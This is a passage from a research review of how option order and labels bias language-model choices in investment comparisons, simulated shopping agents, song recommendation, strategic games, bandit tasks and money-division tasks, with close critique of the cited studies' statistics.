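|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (financial health) | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Environmental and social criteria | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 |
| Risk management | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 |

With a shift of about 80 points, the smallest model mostly named whichever company came first. The largest model was much steadier, and its typical shift was zero on six of the ten criteria. That figure is a kind of median, and order still affected some pairs. Other large models are not necessarily as steady, since Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than its 8B version in the portfolio experiment.

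The slot effect also depended on the adviser's style. With a conservative adviser, the 14B model's shift on growth went from zero to −48.8 points, a strong preference for the company listed second, while its shift on risk management fell from 28.1 points to zero. Dimino and colleagues conclude that conservative wording amplifies the bias in most categories, but the statistic they use measures how consistently the differences point in one direction. On risk management, it rose slightly under the conservative style, from 0.76 to 0.80, even though the typical shift in probability fell to zero.

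These are economic choices, but they differ from choices between gambles because the prompt states no payoffs. The model has to rely on what it learned about the companies in training. If it has only a vague idea of which company has better risk management, it has little besides the order to base its choice on.

### Where the effect arises inside the model

A language model processes its prompt in layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Dimino and colleagues used three methods on the same Qwen2.5 models to find where in the model the order of the companies affects the answer.

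1. They converted the internal representation at each layer and token into provisional scores for the two tickers, as if the model had to answer at that point. The gap between the scores shows where a preference becomes visible.
2. They ranked the two tickers at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, to see when one pulled ahead.
3. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the final gap between the tickers changed. This method intervenes in the model, while the other two only read its state.

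The early layers showed almost no preference. A preference appeared in the middle and late layers, typically after layer 20 in the two smaller models and around layers 35 to 40 in the 14B model. A few attention heads had a strong effect in many prompts. Dimino and colleagues call these universal positional bias heads and list five in the 1.5B model, five in the 7B model and 13 in the 14B model. Between 40 and 46 percent of the influential heads were the same in both wordings of the question.

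This locates a part of the model involved in the comparison, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the bias. The scores compare the first ticker with the second within a single prompt, so a head that helps the model identify the better company also changes them. These contributions cancel in a plain average over both orders of a pair, but they may not cancel when researchers select the heads with the largest effects, as Dimino and colleagues did by keeping those above the 90th percentile. Some of the selected heads may therefore compare companies in general and contribute to the order effect only as a by-product.

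The internal readings also conflict with the models' behaviour in one case. The layer-by-layer ranks suggest that the 7B model slightly favours the second company, but its answers favoured the first on all ten criteria. Dimino and colleagues propose adjusting the heads they identified, but they did not test whether this would remove the bias or whether the model would still choose sensibly.

In an ordinary language model, attention runs only backwards, so the model can use the first option when processing the second, but not the reverse. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, lets attention run both ways between documents and removes the reliance on their order in the prompt. This improved performance by 8 to 10 percentage points when the model judged pairs of reasoning answers. The gain suggests that one-directional attention contributes to position effects,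 but the tests covered judging, document search, molecule design and mathematics, not economic choices.

The closest work on letters that examines a model's internals is on GPT-2, an early and small family of OpenAI models. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao looked for the internal components that make these models consistently choose the first option, "A", on multiple-choice questions. Because the favoured option is both first and labelled A, this bias could again come from either the position or the letter. The prompts in the Qwen2.5 study contained no letters, so its heads can only concern the order. Switching off those heads on menus of portfolios, with the letters swapped between the slots, would show whether one mechanism produces both effects or each has its own.

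## Does a product's place on the page change what an AI shopper buys?

In simulated stores, a product's place on the page affects how often an AI shopper buys it, but the best place depends on the model and on how the store presents its products. Estimates for three models from 2025 imply that each would buy the same product three to nine times as often in its best place as in its worst. But in a 2026 experiment with lists of song titles, place made hardly any difference for most of the 13 models.

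### What reaches the model

A shopping agent is a language model with software that lets it search a store, read the listings and buy. The software can pass the store's products to the model in three forms:

- An image. The software takes a screenshot, and a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, reads the products from it.
- Text. The software takes the words and links from the page's code. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave their agents up to ten search results at a time, each with a title, some content and a web address.
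- Structured data. The store sends a list of records in JSON, a standard text format for data, and the agent never opens a page.

Text and structured data list products in a single sequence, so position means first, second or third. A screenshot usually shows them in a grid, so each product has a row and a column. A model could favour the top row, the left column, the middle of the screen or a single corner, and swapping two products would not show which of these it favours.

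Eight products can be arranged in too many ways to show every arrangement. Song and colleagues rotated each list to measure preferences for particular websites separately from position. The main experiment on grids shuffles the products at random many times and uses a statistical model to separate the effect of position from other effects.

### A mock store with shuffled products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store with eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and copied eight real Amazon listings into each. The store shows each category's eight products in two rows of four. The agent takes a screenshot, and a prompt tells the model that the shopper has no particular requirements. The model must explain its reasoning before it puts one product in the basket. It can't open product pages, so it has to choose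 from the screenshot alone.

They ran 500 versions of each category with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out reasoning models, which respond more slowly. Every version changed several things at random:

- The eight products swapped places.
- One to four products received a "Sponsored" tag, another received "Overall Pick", the store's endorsement, and another a warning that only a few were left.
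- Each price changed by a random factor, which for about two thirds of products lay between 0.74 and 1.35.
- Each rating moved up or down by as much as 80 percent of its distance from five stars.
- The number of reviews changed by a random factor with a wider spread than the one for prices.

Because of the shuffling, a product's place had nothing to do with its quality.

Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives every product on the page a value. It turns the eight values into choice probabilities by the same rule that turns token scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. The value is:

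value = row effect + column effect + badge effects + β₁ × ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The product effect covers whatever stays the same between versions, such as the brand and the picture. The row and column effects are log-odds, measured against the bottom row and the fourth column. Claude Sonnet 4's row effect is 1.224, so if two products differ only in their row, the odds that it chooses the upper one over the lower one are exp(1.224), or 3.4 to 1.

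### Each model has its own best place

The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how often each model would choose the product in each place if all eight products were identical. A model without a position preference would choose each product 12.5 percent of the time.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 77.3% |
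| | bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 74.0% |
| | bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 58.5% |
| | bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 41.5% |

All three models favour the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favours the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A store therefore can't offer a seller one position that is best for all AI shoppers.

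The agent can't learn from the basic prompt that the order is random, so it might treat a high place on the page as a sign of quality. This could explain why GPT-4.1 favours the top left corner, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 chooses that corner less than half as often as the place beside it.

The fitted model assumes that row and column effects add together. If GPT-4.1 had a special preference for the top left corner alone, the fitted model would spread it across the top row and left column, and the 13.1 percent figure for the bottom left corner could be too high.

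### The same products as a list

Allouah and colleagues sent the same randomised products as a JSON list without pictures to check whether the screenshot caused the effect. Position still affected choices, but in a different pattern. If the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first 30 percent of the time and the last 4 percent, with a steady decline in between. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27 percent of the time and each of the others between 8 and 13 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's most frequent choice would be the third product, at 22 percent. The Gemini figures are the least certain because it made only 800 choices, compared with 4,000 for each of the other two models.

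Claude Sonnet 4 chooses the product in the top left corner of a page slightly less often than chance, but it chooses the first record in a list more than twice as often as chance. Which position is chosen most often therefore depends on the format as well as on the model.

In the list version, the model answers with the product's number and name, so number and place may jointly affect its choice, as letter and place do in a menu of lettered options. The prompt also asks for the choice before the reason. In the screenshot version, the models gave their reasons before choosing and still strongly favoured some places, as the small models in the portfolio experiment did.

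### Changes between versions of a model

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products, shuffling only their positions. The estimated effect of being in the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. If all the products were identical, the preview would choose from the top row 48 percent of the time and the official release 64 percent. Both versions avoided the two left columns.

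The update also changed which products sold. A Kenmore washing machine's share fell by about 26 percentage points, and a Fitbit watch's by 25. Position can't explain these changes, because the experiment shuffled the products' positions for both versions.

A position effect can also change while the model's name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the full experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's row effect rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a difference about five times its standard error.

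### A better place against a lower price or a higher rating

Because price and position are in the same formula, the estimates give an exchange rate between them. If a product moves to the top row and its price rises by a factor λ, its value stays the same when

row effect + β₁ × ln(λ) = 0, so λ = exp(−row effect / β₁)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the row effect is 1.224 and β₁ is −1.623, so λ is exp(1.224/1.623), or 2.13. A seller whose product moved up a row could raise its price by 113 percent and keep the same chance of a sale. Allouah and colleagues report the price increase that would offset each advantage, shown in the table.

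| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

To be chosen as often as an otherwise identical product in the top row, a product in the bottom row would have to be about 53 percent cheaper with Claude Sonnet 4, 48 percent cheaper with GPT-4.1 and 15 percent cheaper with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being in the top row has the same effect as an extra 0.25 stars with Claude, 0.13 with GPT-4.1 and 0.06 with Gemini. The star figure is lower for GPT-4.1 than for Claude mostly because GPT-4.1 responds so strongly to ratings.

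The row alone understates the effect of position for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices depend more on the column. The same formula gives a price difference of about 77 percent between the model's worst and best positions. By September, the value of the top row for this model had risen from 17 to 40 percent.

Doubled prices are near the limit of what the experiment tested, since fewer than one product in a hundred had its price raised by a factor of 2.1 or more. The large figures therefore depend on the assumption that equal percentage changes in price always have equal effects. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this assumption by taking their price-equivalents from the observed choices.

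Sellers can buy a better place with advertising, but the "Sponsored" tag that comes with it lowers sales. Even with this penalty, moving from an untagged place in a lower row to a sponsored place in the top row would triple the odds of a sale with Claude Sonnet 4, slightly more than double them with GPT-4.1, and raise them by only 8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Moving a product up a row on a page of identical products would raise its market share by about 14 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 12 with GPT-4.1 and 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewriting a product's description raised its share by an average of 2.7, 5.6 and 4.8 points respectively, so with Gemini a better description may help as much as a higher row.

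### When the products differ in only one respect

The exchange rates describe products that differ in many ways at once. Allouah and colleagues also tested pages on which the eight products were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When the only difference was a 10 percent discount, price almost completely outweighed the effect of place. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the cheaper product every time, and GPT-4.1 missed it in 1.2 percent of trials. The fitted formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only about one time in seven.

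The models did worse with ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one in 28.7 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Newer versions were not always better. Claude Sonnet's failure rate fell from 57.3 percent in version 3.5 to 6.7 percent in version 3.7, then rose to 28.7 percent in version 4.

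Factors other than a product's place on the page may also explain these errors. In their explanations, some models treated all eight products as the same, and others identified the better one but called the difference trivial or a display error. Still, several shopping models bought an inferior product, whereas the better option always had the higher score on the dominance menus of the portfolio experiment.

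### Where the 77 percent comes from

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, writes that Claude Sonnet 4 "selected products from the top half of listings 77% of the time" and that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. He cites the mock store experiment by Allouah and colleagues, who do not report this number. It follows from their row effect for Claude Sonnet 4, because log-odds of 1.224 equal a probability of 77.3 percent.

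The figure is therefore a prediction for eight identical products rather than a count of purchases. The real products differed, and AI shoppers often buy an attractive product even from the bottom row, which pulls the top row's share towards one half. If the fitted formula is right, the top row's share of actual purchases must have been below 77 percent. For products that really were identical, the share might be above 77 percent, since position premiums can be much larger on placebo menus.

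The claim about the other two models holds only for GPT-4.1, where the figure is 74 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 59 percent, or 66 percent with the September estimates.

Affonso also writes that the experiment implies position effects eight to ten times larger than the variation from quality and price, and he sets the parameters of a simulated market to match. The published estimates don't support that ratio, at least for the variation within the experiment. For a product with 4.5 stars, the random changes to the rating had a standard deviation of about 0.23 stars, which shifts Claude Sonnet 4's log-odds of choosing it by 1.1, while placement in the top row shifts them by 1.2. In his simulation, position bias alone lowers consumers' gains by 29.4 percent, but the purchases come from a formula with a strong position effect, not from a language model.

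### The order of viewing and the order of arrival

A shopper often opens products one after another, so order determines when the shopper sees each one. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested this with ABxLab, software that changes a web page before the agent reads it. Their agents had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in the basket. The agents received text from the page code, without pictures. This text covered only the visible part of the page, so they had to scroll for the rest. Before each action, the agent wrote its reasoning and a short note, which stayed available in later steps.

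Cherep and colleagues built 50 pairs of products. The two products in each pair came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points out of 100 and prices within 50 percent of each other. They randomised the order within each pair and added one of ten promotional lines, such as "This product is a best seller!", to the first product, the second or neither. This made 1,500 versions for each of 17 models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In further runs they made the ratings equal, and then the prices too.

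Thirty people were also given the 1,500 versions and made 50 choices each. Seeing a product first raised a person's chance of choosing it by 4 percentage points, roughly a 52 to 48 split. Ratings had an effect of 5 points, prices 9.4 and selling lines 9.9. With only 1,500 choices, the 4-point effect is about one and a half standard errors from zero, by a rough calculation that treats all the choices as independent.

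Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, with the largest effect exceeding 90 points. That maximum covers ratings, prices, selling lines and order together, so it doesn't show the effect of order alone.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied offers that arrive at different times. In this simulated market from Microsoft, a customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors and messages them. The businesses' agents reply and send proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one. Every model showed a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality.

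Arriving first differs from being listed first. A model receives all the options in a list together, so it can compare them before it chooses. When proposals arrive one by one, the agent may accept the first before a second exists. It has stopped searching early, which can be sensible if waiting has drawbacks. A model could do this without preferring the top of a list, or strongly prefer the top of a list and still wait for every offer.

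An experimenter could separate the two by holding all proposals until the last one arrives and then showing them in random order. If the fastest business lost its advantage, early stopping would be the cause. Without such a test, the factor of 10 to 30 can't count as evidence on page position, although Affonso cites it alongside the 77 percent.

### Forty-eight songs in random order

The strongest evidence against a general position effect comes from a study of how AI agents follow each other's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In one condition, every agent saw the titles in a new random order and learned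 nothing about other agents' choices.

Each model made 5,760 picks in this condition, an average of 120 for each of the 48 places. Chance alone moves the count for one place by about 10, so a 20 percent advantage would be noticeable. Most models spread their picks almost evenly. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, showed a modest preference for early places.

People showed a much stronger preference for early options in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let visitors to a website listen to and download songs by unknown bands. When the site listed 48 songs in one column in random order, visitors picked the early ones far more often. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the capacity to go through the whole list.

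This fits the small human effect in ABxLab, because comparing two products takes little effort. A model receives the whole list as input, so it needs no comparable effort to read further. Limited attention can't explain the preference for the top row in the mock store either, since all eight products were in one screenshot.

Music Lab's human visitors heard the songs and chose how many to try, while the models read titles and always picked four. Because of these and other differences, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark.

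Several obvious explanations for the difference between the song list and the mock store don't work:

- The choice of models doesn't explain it fully. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 spread their picks evenly over the song list, yet both leaned heavily towards one letter on the placebo menus of portfolios.
- Text instead of images doesn't explain it, because the effect persisted when the mock store sent a plain list.
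- Nor do the four picks. A model that always spent one of them on the first title would give that place a quarter of all picks instead of about 2 percent.

A more likely explanation is that the song task gave the models better reasons to choose one option over another. An agent with a favourite genre can look for titles that suit it, but the agent in the mock store had no stated needs and faced eight products of the same kind. Model agents also agreed more than people did about which songs were good. Inequality in the songs' shares of recommendations averaged 0.446 for model agents and 0.187 for people, on a scale that runs from 0, where every song receives the same share, towards 1, where one song receives them all. As with the portfolios, position has less influence when the content gives the model a clear preference.

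The evidence for this is indirect because no one has given the same models both tasks. The song study used mostly newer models and none of the three from the main store experiment.

Many real stores sort their products by popularity. In another condition, Hashemi and colleagues showed how many recommendations each song already had and put the most popular songs first. For 12 of the 13 models, this moved the recommendations further from the agents' independent choices than showing the counts next to randomly ordered titles did. Position bias may not be the reason, because the agents knew from the prompt that the list was in order of popularity, which gave them a reason to favour the top. But when each recommendation moves a song up the list for the next agent, even a small preference for early places could turn a chance lead into a lasting one.

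## Do order and labels also affect games, repeated choices and divisions of money?

Order and labels affect both games and repeated choices. When a game gave them no reason to prefer either action, six reasoning models nearly always played the one the prompt listed first. There is hardly any evidence on divisions of money, because few researchers seem to have reordered the recipients.

### A game that calls for a coin toss

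In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions at the same time. Row earns more when the choices match, and Column earns more when they differ. Row does badly with a fixed habit, because Column can learn it and do the opposite. In the standard solution, a mixed-strategy equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that the opponent can't exploit.

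*Do Language Models Mix?*, by Joshua Foster, who also co-wrote the portfolio study, uses a version in which one of Row's prizes varies. The table shows the prizes in dollars when the base prize is 100.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 100 × k, Column 100 | Row 100, Column 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 100, Column 200 | Row 200, Column 100 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every k, because Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent and Column's prizes don't depend on k. Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

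When k is 2, swapping each player's two actions leaves the game unchanged, so only slot and letter distinguish Top from Bottom. A Row player who expects Column to play each side equally often earns 150 dollars on average from either action. The preference d from the mirrored-pair formulas is then zero, so even a tiny position premium decides the answer, as on a placebo menu. Raising k gives this player a reason to prefer Top, which yields an average of 250 dollars at k = 4 and 450 at k = 8, while Bottom still yields 150.

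Foster tested three open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both with reasoning and with a letter as the whole answer. This compares the two ways of answering on the same weights, which the lottery experiments did not do. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered only with reasoning. The next table averages his results at the 100-dollar prize over the six prompt versions that list Top first and the six that list it second. Each share is based on 240 replies for the open-weight models and 60 for the others.

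| Model | Answer | Top's share at k = 2, listed first | Listed second | Top's share at k = 4, listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | letter only | 86% | 12% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | letter only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | letter only | 56% | 47% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | reasoning | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
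| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | reasoning | 98% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | reasoning | 98% | 2% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | reasoning | 98% | 0% | 73% | 50% |

At k = 2, every reasoning model almost always takes the first-listed action. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies across the three base prizes (10, 100 and 1,000 dollars). Because half of the versions list Top first, each model's pooled share of Top is about 50 percent, which makes the models appear to randomise as they would in equilibrium.

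Reasoning did not weaken the order effect here. For Nemotron it practically created one, since the model chose the first-listed action only about 55 percent of the time when it answered with a letter alone. A form of the word "arbitrary" appears in 96.5 percent of Nemotron's k = 2 replies as Row and in 98.5 percent of Qwen's. Both models apparently notice the tie and settle it by taking the first action. The other four use the word in 30 to 41 percent of such replies, and a word count can't show how any of them reached its choice.

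At k = 4 reasoning mostly has the opposite effect. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 still always took the first action, although Top pays 100 dollars more on average against an opponent who chooses evenly. With reasoning, it chose Top in either order. Gemini is a possible exception. Its gap of 23 points is about 2.7 standard errors, but a test of whether all twelve versions share one rate did not detect a difference. When Nemotron played Column, it took the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its reasoned replies. For a Column player who expects Row to choose evenly, both sides pay the same 150 dollars on average at every k.

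The twelve versions also separate the effect of an option's slot from the effect of its letter. When the models answered with a letter alone, Nemotron chose Z over W 74 percent of the time and Qwen chose F over J 64 percent of the time. With reasoning, all six models chose each letter in a pair 47 to 53 percent of the time. In this game, reasoning removed the preference for letters but left a strong preference for a slot wherever the payoffs were tied.

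### When the prompt prescribes the odds

A model may fail to randomise because it chooses not to or because it can't. Foster tested whether models can randomise, using a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt instructs the model to choose one named letter with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability. The table shows what the reasoning models did when the stated probability was one half.

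| Model | Named letter chosen when listed first | Named letter chosen when listed second | First-listed letter chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 75% | 78% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 95% | 25% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 84% | 95% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 92% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35% | 67% | 34% |

Most of the models favour the letter that the instruction names, which is itself a presentation effect. Gemini's two figures average 51 percent, so its pooled result again looks like random choice. Gemma 4 chose the second-listed letter three times out of four, although it always took the first-listed action in the tied game. The position that a model favours therefore depends on the task. Qwen 3 8B's change of sign between two sets of portfolios also suggested this.

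At unequal odds the reasoning models almost always picked the likelier letter, even when the instruction gave it a probability of only two thirds. They failed to randomise, but because they nearly always chose the same letter, order could have little effect. Foster concludes that listing order matters most at one half. Nemotron's letter-only answers are an exception. When the named letter had a probability of one quarter, the model chose it 48 percent of the time if it came first and 90 percent if it came second. This gap is 42 points, compared with 30 at one half.

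A tool that returns random numbers largely solved the problem in this task. The average error across the nine probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0 points. In the game, the models did not always use the tool. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and 8.

### Other games

Earlier models showed order effects in games that don't call for randomising. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested models on the prisoner's dilemma and on the stag hunt, in which both players earn most by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. They varied which label the prompt named first, A or B, independently of which one meant cooperation. In the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 chose the first-named label 84 percent of the time when it answered directly, while GPT-4o chose the second-named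 one 74 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason first reduced these figures to 58 and 65 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same request hardly changed GPT-4o's preference for the second label (72 and 71 percent).

These models are old, and the results don't separate the effect of order from the effects of other parts of the prompt. Herr and colleagues also report that performance fell by 16 to 34 percent when a setup went against a model's biases, but those biases include responses to payoffs and the players' stated goals as well as to order.

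*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open-weight models on all 144 distinct games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each game came in four forms, which crossed the letters J and P with the order of the options in the final question. The paper averages results over the four forms and does not report separate effects for letter and order.

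Their results may still reflect an effect of order or letters. The three models that answered directly chose each action about half the time when both had the same expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to play either one. These models ran without random sampling, so each would give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt. A rate near one half must therefore come from differences between the games or between the four forms. Ferraz and colleagues have published their code and derived data, so others may be able to check whether order or letters are responsible.

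In one of their side experiments, a balanced design hid a label effect almost completely. They added a strong artificial signal to the models' internal activations, which reversed 78 to 99 percent of the decisions. For a given direction of the signal, every large shift was toward the same letter. Because each letter stood for each action equally often, the shifts cancelled out, and the average effect on strategy was near zero. The experiment doesn't measure the models' ordinary preference for letters, because the researchers supplied the signal.

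### From a first choice to a habit

When a model makes a series of choices, each choice affects the information it has for the next one. Psychologists study this with bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which the player repeatedly picks one of several arms and learns only what the chosen arm paid.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a choice between Planet X and Planet Y. Each planet paid 100 gold coins with a probability of 25 percent and nothing otherwise. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt listed all earlier rounds. Each condition had 200 runs, for a total of 20,000 choices. The models almost always started with X. In 90 to 97 percent of runs at a temperature of zero, the model chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 rounds. After a round that paid nothing, DeepSeek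 and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9 percent of the time.

A small preference for one planet can grow in this setting because the prompt shows results only for the planet the model visits. Suppose the model visits X first and finds coins. X now has one success and Y has none, so X looks better and the model returns to it. Y's record stays empty until the model visits it. If the prompt also showed what the other planet would have paid, the two records would soon look alike.

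How much the first choice matters then depends on how many failures in a row it takes for the model to switch planets. Suppose a player starts with X, switches after a set number of failures in a row, and stays for good once a planet has given a reward. It ends up on X in 57 percent of runs if it switches after one failure, 70 percent if after three, and 95 percent if after ten.

The models resemble the impatient player. In the settings Wang and colleagues quote, Gemini-2.5 chose X 61 percent of the time at a temperature of zero, GPT-4.1 about 55 percent and DeepSeek about 50 percent. Individual runs were far from these averages, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points or more, which means many runs settled on Y. Wang and colleagues write that the models "amplified positional order into stubborn one-arm policies". Their figures support the stubbornness better than the role of order.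 The presentation determined which option a model tried first, but early luck seems to have strongly influenced which one it stayed with.

They also don't describe a condition in which the planets swap places or letters. X always came first in both the prompt and the alphabet, so the first choice could reflect either its position or its label. In a second condition, one planet paid 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. X was always the better planet, so the habit of starting there helped. If Y had been the better planet, the impatient player would have ended up stuck on the worse one in 31 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent if it had started with Y.

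To explain the stubbornness, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule:

new value of the chosen planet = old value + A × (reward − old value)

log-odds of choosing Y = τ × (value of Y − value of X)

The learning rate A was low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ, which sets how strictly the choice follows the values, was 5, the highest number that the fit allowed. Wang and colleagues read this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. But the fitted rule may be incomplete. If a reward counts as 1, the value of a regularly visited planet settles near 0.25, and with τ at 5 the rule would choose it over an unrewarded one only 78 percent of the time. The language models stayed far more often. Both options' values also start at zero, so the rule can't produce the initial preference for X. Adding a tendency to repeat the last choice might improve the fit, and Wang and colleagues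 suggest doing so in future work.

*Do Language Models Mix?* reports a contrasting result from a version of its prescribed-odds task in which the models saw their own earlier choices but no rewards. When the prescribed odds were one half, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time, while Nemotron switched only 41 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. Seeing past choices can lead to repetition or to frequent switching, depending on the model and perhaps on whether the history shows rewards.

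*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used a better design for bandits, randomly assigning eight slot machines to the letters A to H in every run and shuffling the order of the two available machines in every round. Names with a meaning need to be studied separately. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares helpful names with misleading ones, and argues that the meaning of a name biases which arms a model explores.

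### Dividing a sum of money

In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to keep and how much to give away. Experiments that reverse the order of the players or of the possible splits seem to be scarce for language models. The easily found ones involve people, which is weak evidence that none exist for models. In the investment tests, models choose between two alternatives, such as the companies in Dimino and colleagues' study or the portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a study of investment bias in language models, also describes order effects only for pairwise decisions in its review of earlier work. These studies don't show whether order matters when a model divides a budget among several funds.

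The closest task is *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which asks a model to divide 10,000 dollars among two, four or five requests for aid and return the amounts as a row of numbers in the order of the requests. The prompt for five requests illustrates the format with the descending amounts 3000, 2500, 2000, 1500 and 1000. A model that partly copied this example would favour early requests for a reason unrelated to need. Rotating the requests through all five places, and reversing the example in half of the prompts, would reveal this bias.

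Order effects would also appear differently in divisions of money than in choices. Suppose a request receives 6,200 dollars when it comes first of two and 5,400 when it comes second. Coming first then adds 400 dollars to the request's share, which would be 5,800 without the order effect. The same request gets the larger sum both times, so a count of reversed choices would miss the effect.

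## Does position only break ties, and what does it cost?

A request for aid that gets 5,400 dollars instead of 6,200 because it was listed second loses 800 dollars. The harm is harder to see when a model picks one of two options. If position only breaks ties, the options are equally good, and taking the first does no more harm than tossing a coin. But position may also change choices that the model would otherwise make on content, and then the user sometimes gets the worse option.

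A model that always takes the first of two identical products may be using position only to break ties, or it may favor the first option even when the products differ. These explanations differ in how different the options must be before order stops mattering.

### The case for harmless ties

Buchanan and Foster write in their introduction that a model's ranking of portfolios stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences does not, and that this instability appears only when the model is nearly indifferent. Their results on dominance menus support this, since position never determined the choice between a better and a worse portfolio.

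*Utility Engineering* goes further in an appendix, claiming that a model forced to choose between options it is indifferent to may express that indifference by consistently picking one letter. The main example is GPT-4o choosing between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum offered | Choice with the money listed first | Choice with the car listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | B, the car | A, the car |
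| 3,000 dollars | A, the money | A, the car |
| 10,000 dollars | A, the money | B, the money |

At 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, the model picks the same outcome in both orders. It answers "A" in both orders only at 3,000 dollars, as it would if it valued the car and the money equally. Of the other models, GPT-4o often leaned towards A on pairs where neither outcome clearly won, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B.

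In the appendix, the researchers also fitted a value for each outcome to a model's choices and used the values to predict held-out choices. Across many models, the predictions were much better when the researchers first averaged the answers over both option orders. Averaging turns "always A" into an even split, and they take the improvement as strong evidence that such answers should be read that way.

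### What the car example leaves open

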